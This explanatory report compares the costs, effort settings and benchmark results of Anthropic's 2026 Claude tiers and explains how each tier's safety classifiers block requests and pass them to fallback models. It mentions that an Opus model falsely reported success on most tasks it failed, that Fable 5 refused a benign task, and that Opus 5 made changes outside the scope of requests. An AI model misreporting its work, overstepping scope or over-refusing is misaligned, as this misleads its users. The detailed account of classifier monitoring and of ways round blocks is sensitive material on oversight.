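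At max effort, Opus 5 used about as many tokens as Fable 5 on CursorBench and around 50% to 60% more on the other two tests. The higher use is a little surprising, because business customers had complained about how many tokens Fable 5 used, as Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune in *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*. At high effort on AA-Briefcase, Opus 5 did cost less than half as much as Fable 5, and it scored higher, with 1,606 points against 1,574, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

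A smaller test by the developers of Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, also found the two models about equally accurate. Each model attempted 21 programming tasks three times. Ruby on Rails (2026) reports that Opus 5 succeeded in 92% of its 63 runs, the most of any model, and Fable 5 in 90%. That difference is too small to be meaningful, and Fable 5 might have come out ahead if it hadn't refused a task worded like a security report. The Opus 5 runs cost about $120 in total, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 73% of its runs for 91 cents.

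The comparison with Opus 4.8 is less favorable to Opus 5, which has the same token price but cost 13% more per task on the Intelligence Index at max effort. According to Artificial Analysis, Opus 5 can outperform both Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 for less money at high and xhigh effort. An Opus 4.8 customer who wanted to hold costs down could therefore switch to Opus 5 and use a lower effort setting.

The $1.53 for Sonnet 5 seems to reflect a temporary discount. In June, Artificial Analysis measured $2.29 per task at the standard price, and Anthropic was charging one-third less until September, which brings the figure to $1.53. At its standard price, Sonnet 5 at max effort would have cost more per task than Opus 5.

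Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in its index. Its *Claude Opus 5* page now lists a score of 44 and a cost of $11.82 per task, neither of which is comparable with the July figures.

Epoch AI, a research institute, calculates another combined score. Opus 5 scored 159 overall and Fable 5 scored 161, and both scored 161 on software engineering alone, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. GPT-5.6 Sol led both rankings.

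GPT-5.6 Sol also cost about a quarter less per task than Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that Sol scored 59 on the Intelligence Index at $1.54 per task. Half of Fable 5's price was still high in July 2026, so someone who didn't need a Claude model had a good reason to consider other companies' models.

### Where Fable 5 stayed ahead

Fable 5 led Opus 5 only slightly in coding. Its lead on DeepSWE was 0.9 points, or about one task out of 113. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software repairs, it scored 80% to Opus 5's 79.2%. Both results fit the claim that Opus 5 "comes close" to Fable 5.

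The gap was wider on HealthBench Professional, which consists of 525 conversations written by physicians about consultations, records and research. Opus 5 scored 59.8% and Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, scored 66.0%. Both figures include a penalty for long answers. Without it, Opus 5 scored higher, at 73.4% to 70.3%, according to Anthropic. Opus 5 covered more of what the graders were looking for but used more words, which add to the cost and to a busy clinician's reading time.

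On a legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, Opus 5 fully completed 11.7% of the tasks in a private set. Fable 5 completed 13.3%, according to mejba.me, a personal blog that reprinted figures from Anthropic's launch table. A task counts as complete only if the work meets every criterion, and the median task in the public version has 56 criteria. Opus 5 met 94.1% of the criteria in the private set, so the work it failed on was typically close to complete. A law firm that reviews every draft might care more about the 94.1% than the 11.7%.

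Fable 5 also answered more factual questions correctly than Opus 5 in Artificial Analysis's tests, and Opus 5 answered more than Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis attributes these differences to the models' sizes. Opus 5 guessed more often than Opus 4.8. Its hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should decline to answer, was 50%, 14 points higher than Opus 4.8's. These results matter less when the model can look things up.

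The claim is harder to judge for projects that a model handles alone for days, because most of the published tests are much shorter. Opus 5 took an average of 36 minutes per AA-Briefcase task at max effort. Forlini reported that Anthropic still recommended Fable 5 for advanced work, including these long projects.

The closest test is probably ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled version and documentation. Anthropic gave each model five rounds of up to a million tokens each. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 both finished at 93%, three points above Opus 4.8. This is some evidence that Opus 5 can keep up with Mythos 5 on long coding jobs with a clear goal. Projects that last days usually also require deciding what to do next, which ProgramBench hardly tests. Anthropic's recommendation may be sound, but these results neither support nor refute it.

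### The effort setting

Customers can't negotiate the token price, but they can use the effort setting to influence how many tokens the model uses. The setting affects everything the model produces, including reasoning, tool calls and answers. Anthropic's *Effort* describes it as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", so a low setting doesn't cap the cost of a difficult request.

Opus 5 has five settings, and high is the default in the API and Claude Code. The table combines Anthropic's advice with results from two tests. Vals.ai, another independent tester, ran the programming benchmark Vibe Code Bench.

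| Setting | Anthropic's advice for Opus 5 | AA-Briefcase score | Vibe Code Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Short, well-defined tasks and quick replies | 1,223 | 76.7% |
| Medium | A cheaper step down from the default | 1,470 | 82.0% |
| High | The starting point for most work | 1,606 | 89.8% |
| Xhigh | Demanding coding and long agent tasks | 1,693 | 88.3% |
| Max | Work where ability matters more than cost | 1,720 | 88.4% |

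For routine work, Anthropic recommends using the low and medium settings "liberally" wherever the customer's own tests show that quality holds up. At launch, it suggested starting with xhigh for coding and agent work, The Decoder reported. Its current documentation suggests starting with high and moving up for demanding jobs. The Vibe Code Bench results are consistent with the newer advice, since the two highest settings cost more and scored slightly lower. According to The Decoder, Vals.ai says those settings tend to produce more complicated programs, which contain errors more often.

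On AA-Briefcase, which tests office work, each step up in setting improved the score, by contrast. Xhigh cost $14.26 per task, 37% more than high, and max cost 71% more than high. Tasks took 34 minutes at xhigh and 36 at max, compared with 26 at high. The extra cost and time might be acceptable for an important report, but probably not for hundreds of routine ones.

In Anthropic's own Frontier-Bench runs, low effort used 64% fewer output tokens than xhigh, but the score fell from 44.4% to 25%. Low effort therefore used about a third fewer output tokens per successful task. It is good value if failures are easy to spot and cheap to redo, but not if an engineer needs an hour to find each one.

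On Opus 5, lowering the effort setting mainly reduces reasoning, so it doesn't reliably shorten the visible answer. Anthropic says Opus 5 tends to write longer answers than Opus 4.8 and advises customers to specify the length they want in the prompt.

#### When max scores below xhigh

In two of the launch results, Opus 5 scored slightly lower at max effort than at xhigh, even though max costs more. These were Frontier-Bench v0.1 and Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, which measures how well models carry out programming tasks on their own. On Frontier-Bench, Opus 5 scored 43% at max and 44.4% at xhigh, a difference Anthropic considers within the noise. The extra effort apparently didn't improve performance there, but there is little reason to think it made it worse.

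An explanation that circulated at the time concerns a different benchmark with a similar name, FrontierCode, made by the AI company Cognition. It checks whether a code change works and stays within the scope of the request. The Decoder described two solutions to the same problem, shown by Cheng-Yuan Lee, one of the benchmark's developers. At low effort, Opus 5 fixed the problem by changing one character. At xhigh, it also rewrote 34 lines of surrounding code. FrontierCode counts extra changes like these as errors because a programmer would have to review them all.

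Anthropic found the same tendency. Opus 5 got its best score on FrontierCode's main set, 53.4%, at medium effort, almost matching Fable 5's best of 53.5%. A short instruction to stay within the scope of the task restored performance at higher effort settings on most of the affected tasks. Anthropic left this instruction out of the official runs, but customers can add it to their prompts at almost no cost.

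Lee's example doesn't explain the dips on Frontier-Bench or the Coding Agent Index, because he was describing how FrontierCode grades its tasks. The same habit might have affected the Coding Agent Index, but nobody seems to have shown that it did.

### Customers' reports of savings

Several customers quoted in Anthropic's launch announcement described efficiency gains. One in the legal field reported similar performance with 26% fewer tokens, and another reported better results on a trading benchmark with about a seventh of the reasoning tokens. In a financial modelling test, Opus 5 took 60% less time and was nine percentage points more accurate.

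These customer statements may all be accurate, but Anthropic chose which ones to quote, and a company that found Opus 5 more expensive is unlikely to appear in the announcement. Most of the statements also compare Opus 5 with Opus 4.8, so they don't test the claim about Fable 5. The legal customer compared Opus 5 at lower effort settings with Opus 4.8 at max, which makes some saving likely. The statements are best read as examples of work where savings are possible.

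There is a smaller reason for caution about Anthropic's own cost charts. For several search and research tests, the company used actual bills for Opus 5 but had to estimate some of the other models' costs.

### Running your own test

The published savings over Fable 5 range from 20% on AA-Briefcase at max effort to almost two-thirds on OSWorld 2.0. That is too wide a range to budget from. A customer can get a more useful figure from a small test on their own work:

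1. Collect about 30 tasks from recent work, including some long ones. A few long sessions often account for much of a bill, and a sample of short tasks would miss them.
2. Write down what makes a result acceptable before running anything. For code, this might mean that it passes the tests and changes nothing outside the request.
3. Choose two models and two effort settings, such as medium and high, and run every task in all four combinations. Keep the prompts, tools and caching the same.
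4. Calculate the cost of each run from the usage figures that the API returns. If a safety classifier sends part of the work to another model, use that model's prices for that part.
5. Hide the model names from the people who judge the results, and have them check the work itself. In one analysis of AutomationBench failures, Zapier found that an Opus model had wrongly reported success in 72% of the tasks it failed.
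6. For each combination, add up the cost of all the runs, including the failures, and divide by the number of accepted results.

This makes 120 runs. The test would cost about $1,500 if the tasks were as expensive as those on CursorBench at max effort, but most tasks are far cheaper.

The calculation should include the time people spend checking the results. If checking each result takes $5 worth of someone's time, the cost per accepted result on the CursorBench figures rises from $11.76 to $18.90 for Opus 5 and from $24.57 to $31.66 for Fable 5. Opus 5's saving falls from 52% to 40%, because checking a result costs the same whichever model produced it.

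Thirty tasks are enough to reveal a large difference in cost but not a small difference in quality. If a model's true acceptance rate is 70%, luck will often move the result by two or three tasks. When two combinations finish that close together, it helps to look at the tasks that only one of them passed and rerun those a few times. If each passes some tasks that the other fails, the customer can reasonably choose the cheaper combination. If the cheaper one keeps failing on the same kind of task, it may be enough to send only that kind to the more expensive model.

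## Choosing among Haiku, Sonnet, Opus, Fable and Mythos in summer 2026

Choosing the cheapest model that can handle each kind of task requires knowing what each model costs and which tasks it can do well enough. The table shows Anthropic's token prices on 24 July 2026, the day it released Opus 5. The last two columns show what the report summary (4,000 tokens in, 400 out) and the agent session priced earlier would cost at those prices, assuming every model uses the same number of tokens.

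| Model | Token price | Report summary | Agent session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | $1/$5 | 0.6 cents | $0.50 |
| Sonnet 5 | $2/$10 | 1.2 cents | $0.99 |
| Opus 5 | $5/$25 | 3 cents | $2.48 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | $10/$50 | 6 cents | $4.95 |

Opus costs 2.5 times as much as Sonnet, which is the largest proportional step in price. The other two steps each double the price. On Anthropic's rate card for 31 August, each of the five models has cache prices set at the same multiples of its input price, so a customer can reprice a whole bill for another model with one multiplication. For example, multiplying an Opus 5 bill by 0.4 gives the Sonnet 5 bill for the same tokens.

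The cheaper models are also faster. Anthropic rates Haiku 4.5 as "fastest", Sonnet 5 as "fast", Opus 5 as "moderate" and Fable 5.1, the next version of Fable, as "slower".

### What each tier was for

Anthropic says it trains every Claude model for coding, agent work and office work, and that the tiers differ mainly in how hard a problem they can reliably handle. A customer therefore has to recognise when a task is too hard for the tier they are using.

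*Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) suggests switching to a more capable model if the current one had all the relevant information, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong. If it skipped a file or didn't run the tests, a higher effort setting is the better fix. Hallie, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, published this advice on 7 July, about two weeks before Opus 5 came out.

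#### Haiku 4.5

Anthropic recommended Haiku 4.5 for quick answers, basic summaries and extracting facts from a text. For programmers, Anthropic's *Models, usage, and limits in Claude Code* also recommends it for mechanical work such as renaming things and writing boilerplate. Haiku 4.5 cost a third of Sonnet 4's usual price, and Anthropic said the model's reasoning rivalled Sonnet 4's.

Haiku 4.5 accepted prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, while the other tiers accepted a million. Its knowledge stopped in February 2025, almost a year before Sonnet 5's, so it was likely to make mistakes about recent software unless the prompt included the documentation. More effort couldn't fix either limit, so either was a reason to move up to Sonnet, as was any job with several dependent steps.

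Moving from Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 5 probably cost more than the price list suggests. Sonnet 5 splits the same text into about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6, according to a line in Anthropic's technical notes that the developer and blogger Simon Willison pointed out. If Haiku 4.5 uses the same tokenizer as Sonnet 4.6, which is likely given its age, Sonnet 5 costs about 2.6 times as much as Haiku 4.5 for the same text instead of twice as much.

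#### Sonnet 5

Anthropic recommended Sonnet for everyday coding, analysis and writing. Sonnet was also the usual choice for customer-facing services that need quick replies, and for the many small helper agents that a larger model may direct.

When Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 on 30 June, it described the model as close to Opus 4.8 in performance. Artificial Analysis found Sonnet 5 just ahead of Opus 4.8 on both of its office-work tests, but Sonnet 5 was behind on hard reasoning and factual knowledge. It scored 17% on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, 14 points better than Sonnet 4.6 but still below the Opus models.

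Sonnet 5 got its good office results by taking more turns. At max effort it took around three times as many as Sonnet 4.6 on those tests, and on one of them about six times as many as it did at low effort. Anthropic's own charts showed the best value at medium effort. Customers who needed better results could raise the effort, but at max effort Sonnet 5 cost more per task than Opus 5 did at high effort and produced worse results. It therefore made sense to switch to Opus before raising Sonnet to max effort.

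#### Opus 5

Anthropic recommended Opus for difficult debugging, changes that affect many parts of a program, software design decisions, and professional work that depends on long reasoning. In one example from the launch announcement, Anthropic gave Opus 5 a drawing of a machine part and asked for code that would rebuild it as a 3D model, but provided no way to view the drawing. Opus 5 wrote its own image-analysis program, recovered the shape from the raw pixels and built the part. It did this repeatedly, while no competing model succeeded in five attempts.

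The same persistence can waste money on small jobs. Anthropic warns that Opus 5 delegates to helper agents more readily than earlier models and checks its own work without being told to. Developers who leave old "double-check" instructions in their prompts pay for checking that adds nothing. Anthropic advises deleting those instructions and limiting the number of helpers.

Moving up to Fable made sense if a customer's own tests showed that Opus fell short of the standard they required. Otherwise, Opus was the better choice because it was faster and cheaper.

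#### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable was for the hardest problems and for agents that run for a very long time. Hallie compares it to a specialist who has seen problems almost no one else has, with Opus as the expert and Sonnet as a very good generalist. In Anthropic's testing, Fable 5 finished jobs that Opus and Sonnet couldn't complete at any effort setting. But the Opus model in early July was Opus 4.8, and Anthropic published no equivalent comparison with Opus 5.

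Anthropic also says that larger models such as Fable tend to have more wisdom, creativity and writing skill than their benchmark scores suggest. This is hard to check because these are the qualities that benchmarks measure worst. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to say it, since Fable is expensive and its scores no longer stand out. Still, Fable 5's better factual recall in independent tests suggests a real difference that most task-based tests would miss. A publisher or research group could test Anthropic's claim at little expense by having its editors compare unlabelled drafts from both models.

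Paying for Fable made little sense for biology, because its safeguards blocked many biology requests and, from 24 July, passed them to Opus 5.

Mythos 5 was the same model as Fable at the same price, not a higher tier. An organisation had reason to choose it only if Fable's safeguards interfered with its work and Anthropic was willing to approve the organisation.

### How far Opus 5 changed the lineup

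The lineup had the same five tiers before and after the 24 July release. Opus 5 kept the price of Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's documentation from June already listed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at $10/$50.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, customers who paid for a higher tier could generally expect better results. Opus 5 then scored higher than Fable on several tests of office work, computer use and hard technical problems, at half the token price, so price was no longer a reliable guide to which generally available model would do a job best.

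Spending figures suggest that businesses had never stopped using the Opus line, although *Claude Debuts Another Opus* treats the release as a comeback. Willison (2026) reproduced a breakdown of July's spending on Anthropic by model from Ramp, which issues corporate credit cards and uses billing data from 70,000 companies. The ten models listed account for 63% of the total, and the table groups them by tier.

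| Tier | Share of July spending | Largest single model |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 40.8% | Opus 4.8, 28.0% |
| Sonnet | 13.2% | Sonnet 4.6, 8.3% |
| Fable | 8.0% | Fable 5, 8.0% |
| Haiku | 1.0% | Haiku 4.5, 1.0% |

Opus 5 was on sale for only the last eight days of the month and accounted for 3.5 percentage points of the Opus share. Excluding Opus 5, companies still spent more than four times as much on Opus as on Fable. Opus was already the everyday model for these customers before Opus 5 improved on it.

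If the pace of those eight days held for a full month, the share would be about 14%, well above Fable 5's. The projection is rough because companies often try a new model heavily in its first week. Willison thought the figures supported the idea that Fable's cost had made it less popular. That seems right, although its safeguards and data rules probably put some companies off too.

Spending also understates how much the cheaper models are used. A dollar buys ten times as many Haiku 4.5 tokens as Fable 5 tokens. If the mix of input, output and cached tokens was similar, Haiku's 1% of spending paid for slightly more tokens than Fable's 8%.

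Opus also remained a stand-in for Fable. On the day Anthropic began promoting Opus 5 for everyday use, the model took over the biology requests blocked on Fable, while Opus 4.8 kept handling the blocked cybersecurity requests.

Opus 5 narrowed Fable's already narrow role. Two weeks earlier, Hallie had advised saving Fable for tasks that needed it. Opus 5 could do a lot that Opus 4.8 couldn't, so fewer tasks needed Fable. Those that still did were mostly projects lasting days and work that depends on recalling facts or writing well.

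Opus 5 also weakened the case for combining models. In Anthropic's "advisor strategy", a cheaper model does the work and calls a stronger one for guidance at key points. Anthropic says that on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as its advisor came within 10% of Fable 5's score at 63% of the price. Opus 5 alone came within one point of Fable 5 there. It was also cheaper than the combination unless it used over a quarter more tokens than Fable 5. A team that built an advisor system in early July might have been able to replace it with Opus 5 alone a few weeks later.

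Sonnet 5 lost the most from the comparison. In June, its selling point was that it performed nearly as well as the best Opus model, but this was true for only 24 days. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, it was three points behind Opus 4.8 but eight behind Opus 5. Its remaining selling points were price and speed, which made its planned price increase awkward.

### Sonnet 5's temporary price that became permanent

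Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 at an introductory price of $2/$10 until 31 August. From 1 September the price was to be $3/$15, the same as Sonnet 4.6.

Critics objected to the planned $3/$15 price even though it matched the old one. The same text comes to about 30% more tokens on Sonnet 5, so the price would have been equivalent to $3.90/$19.50 under the old count. Sonnet 5 also used more tokens to finish a task. The Decoder accused Anthropic of hiding price increases behind unchanged token rates, citing Artificial Analysis's finding that the average task cost $2.29 at the standard price, about twice as much as on Sonnet 4.6.

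On 10 August, Anthropic added a note to its launch post saying that Sonnet 5's $2/$10 price was now permanent and the increase was cancelled. The rate card for 31 August confirms this. It gives $2/$10 as the model's list price, and its list prices exclude promotions.

The criticism is much weaker at the permanent price of $2/$10. The same text costs about 13% less to send to Sonnet 5 than to Sonnet 4.6, even with the higher token count. At max effort, the average task on the Intelligence Index costs roughly a third more with Sonnet 5 than with Sonnet 4.6, but Sonnet 5 scored six points higher. Customers satisfied with the old level of quality can lower the effort setting.

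Anthropic did not say why it kept Sonnet 5's lower price. Opus 5 may have been one reason, since Anthropic made the decision 17 days after releasing it. At $3/$15, Sonnet 5 at max effort would have cost more per task than Opus 5, the better model, so customers would have had little reason to use Sonnet 5 for demanding tasks. Cheaper models from other companies could have led to the same decision.

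Because Sonnet 5's price stayed at $2/$10, Opus 5 now costs 2.5 times as much per token as Sonnet 5, instead of 1.67 times as much under the planned Sonnet 5 price.

### Sonnet or Opus for everyday work

Anthropic's launch announcement describes Opus 5 as a model for everyday use. Its help page for Claude Code calls Sonnet "the right choice for the large majority of coding work" and recommends switching to Opus only when a problem needs it. Anthropic's *A guide to cost visibility and control in Claude* recommends that administrators give the most capable models to the teams with the hardest work and start everyone else on Sonnet. Its general guide to the models recommends starting with the most intelligent generally available model, which in July was Fable 5, and lowering the effort setting to control cost. A customer following Anthropic's advice could therefore have started with Sonnet,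 Opus or Fable, depending on which page they read.

Much of the conflict arises because Anthropic was writing for different readers. The pages that favour Sonnet are for people who share a fixed allowance or budget, most of whom do routine work most of the time. The advice to start with the most capable model is more useful to a developer building a new product. If a weak model fails, the developer can't easily tell whether the model or the setup is at fault, and using a strong model rules out the first cause. Once the product works, the developer can try cheaper models until one fails.

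Some of the advice is probably also out of date. The Claude Code page says that Opus costs "several times more per turn than Sonnet". On token price alone, that was true when Opus cost $15/$75 and Sonnet $3/$15, a ratio of 5. The ratio later fell to 1.67, then rose to 2.5 with Sonnet 5.

The autumn version of Anthropic's *Choosing the right model* tells developers that most workloads start with Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5. It still gives them the option of starting with the cheapest tier and upgrading only when tests reveal a specific gap.

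For someone choosing in July, I would give more weight to the type of work than to any general default. Anthropic's cost guide usefully distinguishes tasks that are hard from tasks that are only large. Reading ten thousand invoices is a large job, but each invoice is easy to read, so using Opus adds cost without adding much accuracy. A disputed insurance claim may be a short job that needs careful judgment. In Anthropic's example, a frontier model helps an adjuster assess a complex claim while Haiku sorts the accompanying documents.

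Programmers can also split a single job between models. Claude Code's `opusplan` setting uses Opus to write a plan and Sonnet to carry it out. Switching costs more at first because Sonnet 5 can't use Opus 5's cache. With 100,000 tokens of history, storing the conversation again costs 25 cents, while Opus 5 could have reread it for 5 cents. Each later call saves 3 cents on rereading, so the switch pays for itself after about seven more calls, or fewer once Sonnet's cheaper output is included. Switching isn't worthwhile for a plan that takes only two or three calls to execute.

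### Why Opus 5 cost $5/$25

In its announcement, Anthropic presents Opus 5 as efficient enough for daily use but doesn't explain how it set the price. In its migration guide, it calls the model a "drop-in upgrade" for Opus 4.8 at the same pricing. Keeping the price the same has an obvious commercial advantage, since customers who already have a budget for Opus don't need approval for a new one. Other explanations for the price come from outsiders or have to be inferred.

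#### Competition

The most common explanation is pressure from cheaper rivals. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 on 9 July and, as Forlini noted, had also advertised its economical use of tokens. Cost per task is a better measure than token price, especially when comparing companies whose models split text differently. GPT-5.6 Sol came within two points of Opus 5 on the Intelligence Index and cost about a quarter less per task. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 57. It is an open-weights model, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run it, and the companies that host it have to compete with one another on price.

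Competition is a good explanation for why Opus 5 didn't cost more, since raising the price to match the improvement in performance would have widened the gap with Sol. But it doesn't explain why Opus 5 didn't cost less. Anthropic would have had to charge about $3.80/$19 to match Sol's cost per task at max effort. Artificial Analysis also found Opus 5 slightly worse value than the GPT-5.6 models at lower effort settings, which a customer trying to save money would use.

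*Claude Debuts Another Opus* calls Opus 5 "still quite pricey" and suggests instead that Anthropic is betting that customers in fields such as software engineering and cybersecurity will pay extra for a more knowledgeable model. This fits the price better than a price war does.

#### Complaints about large bills

Forlini connected the Opus 5 launch to business customers' wider concern about the cost of AI. Anthropic clearly had these customers in mind when it advertised near-Fable performance for half the price. But they had complained mainly about how many tokens Fable 5 used, and a lower token price only partly addresses that. The effort setting, which predates Opus 5, addresses it more directly.

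#### Limited computing capacity

In July, AI companies had to divide a limited supply of chips between training new models and running existing ones. Willison (2026) wrote in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions because it was concerned about capacity, and that competition from GPT-5.6 Sol had made the plan untenable. He was writing about subscriptions six days before the Opus 5 release, so this is only indirect evidence about the price of Opus 5.

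Limited computing capacity may have given Anthropic another reason to price Opus 5 well below Fable 5. Artificial Analysis places Opus 5 in a smaller size class, and smaller models generally need less computing for each token. Each customer who switched from Fable 5 to Opus 5 would then have freed some capacity, and a large price gap encourages switching. But a company that was very short of chips would also have had reason to charge more for Opus 5 to hold down demand. Capacity could have pushed the price in either direction, so I don't think it explains much unless we know how short Anthropic was.

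#### What the price says about profit

Knowing Anthropic's margin on Opus 5 would help to choose between these explanations, because a thin margin would suggest that competition had forced the price down, while a large one would suggest that customers were paying a premium.

The revenue side is easy to estimate. The agent session described earlier involves 2.15 million tokens and costs $2.475, so Anthropic takes in about $1.15 per million tokens, far less than either headline rate. To calculate the margin, an outsider would also need to know:

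- how much computing time Opus 5 needs for fresh input, cached input and output
- what Anthropic pays for that time, and how much of it sits idle
- how far large customers' prices fall below the list price, and what share Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep when they sell the model.

Anthropic hasn't disclosed the size or design of Opus 5, so even the first item is guesswork. Company-wide accounts, such as those in its securities filing of autumn 2026, aren't enough to provide the answer because they combine the revenue and costs of every model.

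Anthropic's prices are a poor guide to its costs. By 31 August, it was charging $0.25 per million cache reads on Fable 5.1, a quarter of the Fable 5 rate, while input and output prices stayed the same. Either Anthropic had found a much cheaper way to provide cache reads, or the old price had included a lot of profit.

### Routing 1,000 tasks a day

Suppose a software team has 1,000 tasks a day for its agents. It sends the 700 it considers routine to Sonnet 5, the 250 it considers hard to Opus 5, and the 50 it considers very hard to Fable 5. For simplicity, assume that all the tasks are about the same size.

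The result depends on how many tokens each model uses. The first cost column below assumes that every model uses the same tokens per task as in the agent session. The second uses the average costs per task that Artificial Analysis measured in July at max effort: $1.53 for Sonnet 5, $2.03 for Opus 5 and $2.75 for Fable 5.

| Arrangement | Daily cost with equal tokens | Daily cost at measured averages |
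|---|---|---|
| Everything on Sonnet 5 | $990 | $1,530 |
| Everything on Opus 5 | $2,475 | $2,030 |
| Everything on Fable 5 | $4,950 | $2,750 |
| Routed 700/250/50 | $1,559 | $1,716 |

Routing saves 37% in the first case and 15% in the second, compared with using Opus 5 for everything. The second saving is smaller because Sonnet 5 used more tokens than Opus 5, which offset much of its lower price. A team that runs Sonnet 5 at medium effort on routine work should end up closer to the first case. However, routine tasks tend to be short, so moving 70% of the tasks to Sonnet shifts less than 70% of the spending.

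Sorting all 1,000 tasks with Haiku 4.5 costs only about $2.25 a day if it reads a 2,000-token description of each one and replies with a 50-token label.

Mistakes in sorting tasks between the models cost more. Suppose Sonnet 5 fails some tasks that Opus 5 can complete, and Opus 5 has to redo them. At the measured averages, Sonnet saves 50 cents per task and each failure costs another $2.03, so Sonnet is cheaper until it fails about 25% of its tasks. If each failure also takes $5 worth of someone's time, the limit drops to 7%. If both models used the same number of tokens, the limits would be 60% and 20%. A team can estimate its own failure rate by running a few dozen routine tasks on both models and counting the ones that only Opus gets right.

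Sending the 50 hardest tasks to Fable 5 instead of Opus 5 adds between $36 and $124 a day. If each failure on these tasks costs an hour of an engineer's time, worth $100, Fable 5 has to succeed on only one to three more tasks in every hundred than Opus 5 to justify its price. But Opus 5 did better than Fable 5 on several of the July tests, so the team should check that Fable 5 achieves this on its own hardest tasks before paying for it every day.

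## Checking which requests each tier will accept

Anthropic's tiers differ in which requests they accept as well as in price, and a more expensive model can be less useful for some work. In late July 2026, Fable 5's safeguards blocked most biology questions and passed them to Opus 5, so a biologist who asked Fable 5 about a virus would probably have received an answer from Opus 5. Asking Opus 5 directly would have cost less.

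The table combines two companion pages from Anthropic, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, with the company's billing rules as of September 2026.

| Request | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Charge if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching source code for vulnerabilities | Answers | Often passes it to Opus 4.8 | No |
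| Scanning compiled programs, penetration testing, generating exploits | Passes it to Opus 4.8 | Passes it to Opus 4.8 | No |
| Everyday health and biology questions | Answers | Mostly answers since August | Yes |
| Virology, toxicology, molecular design | Answers, with safeguards like those on Opus 4.8 | Passes most of it to Opus 5 | Yes |
| Some work on building frontier language models | Answers | Passes it to an Opus model | Yes |
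| Reproducing the model's private reasoning | Blocks it | Blocks it | Yes |

Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a weakness.

The block in the last row can affect developers who mean no harm. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that a prompt may trigger it by telling the model to fill in a "reasoning" field or a scratchpad before answering. Anthropic recommends no other model for the retry, so the developer has to change the prompt, for example by asking for a short explanation instead.

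### What happens to a flagged request

Opus 5's cybersecurity check has two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic by monitoring the model's internal activity. Anything suspicious goes to a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memory, so a web page can trigger a block even if the user typed nothing unusual.

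In the Claude apps and Claude Code, a fallback works like this:

1. A classifier flags the request, either before the model answers or partway through.
2. The app runs the same request on a less capable model in the same conversation.
3. A notice tells the user about the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
4. The conversation stays on the less capable model until the user switches back.

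Switching back may trigger the same block, because the original request is still in the conversation. Editing that request often helps. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

API customers have to switch fallbacks on. Otherwise, a request blocked at the start returns an empty answer with the stop reason "refusal". This counts as a successful response, so software that checks only for errors could show its user a blank page. Setting the `fallbacks` option to "default" makes the API retry the request on the model that Anthropic recommends for that kind of block. Developers can instead choose up to three fallback models themselves. If the fallback model is overloaded, the customer still gets the refusal.

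For about an hour after a fallback, the API usually sends later turns of that conversation straight to the model that answered. This saves the customer from paying for repeated refusals, but one flag early in a long session can move the rest of the work to a weaker model.

#### Who gets paid for what

Anthropic bills each attempt at the rates of the model that ran it. If Opus 4.8 answers for Opus 5, the token price stays the same, since both models cost $5/$25. If it answers for Fable 5, the customer pays half the Fable rate for the answer.

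A refused request may also cost money. If a classifier stops an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and for whatever the model had already written. If it blocks the request before any output, the charge depends on the category, with biology blocks billed and cybersecurity blocks free. Anthropic says it charges for the categories where it measures few false alarms, to discourage people from probing its safeguards on a large scale.

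The report summary costs 6 cents on Fable 5 and 3 cents on Opus 5. If Fable 5's biology classifier blocks the request at the start, the customer pays 4 cents for the input to Fable 5 and 3 cents for the answer from Opus 5, for a total of 7 cents, which is 1 cent more than a successful answer from Fable 5.

Switching models in a long conversation would also mean paying to cache the whole history again, but Anthropic gives a credit to cover this. The API applies the credit automatically for customers who use the `fallbacks` option. Those who write their own retry have to claim it, and AWS says that on its platform they must do so within five minutes and resend the same request.

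### What 85% fewer interventions means

Anthropic estimates that cybersecurity classifiers will intervene 85% less often on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. At that rate, a developer who had 50 of 1,000 requests flagged on Fable 5 would have seven or eight flagged for the same work on Opus 5.

The difference matters more for agents, because a single flag can affect a whole session. If each call has a 1% chance of a flag on Fable 5 and a 0.15% chance on Opus 5, the chance of at least one flag in 40 calls is about 33% on Fable 5 and 6% on Opus 5. This assumes the calls are independent, but real flags probably cluster in sessions about security, so most sessions would have a lower chance of a flag and a few a much higher one.

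The Frontier-Bench runs described earlier showed a similar drop in interventions between the two models. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because Frontier-Bench also includes biology tasks.

An average also doesn't show how much the improvement over Fable 5 depends on the user's work. Someone who scans source code should see a large improvement, while a penetration tester should see little because both models block penetration testing.

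Customers moving from Opus 4.8 face the opposite change. Anthropic's launch announcement describes Opus 5's safeguards as similar to those on Opus 4.8, with stronger limits on a narrow range of cybersecurity tasks. The system card says the cybersecurity safeguards match Fable 5's apart from the permission to search source code. These descriptions are compatible because the biology rules resemble those of Opus 4.8 and the cybersecurity rules resemble those of Fable 5. A security team that treats Opus 5 as a "drop-in upgrade" could therefore find that it blocks work Opus 4.8 accepted.

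### The evidence on cybersecurity

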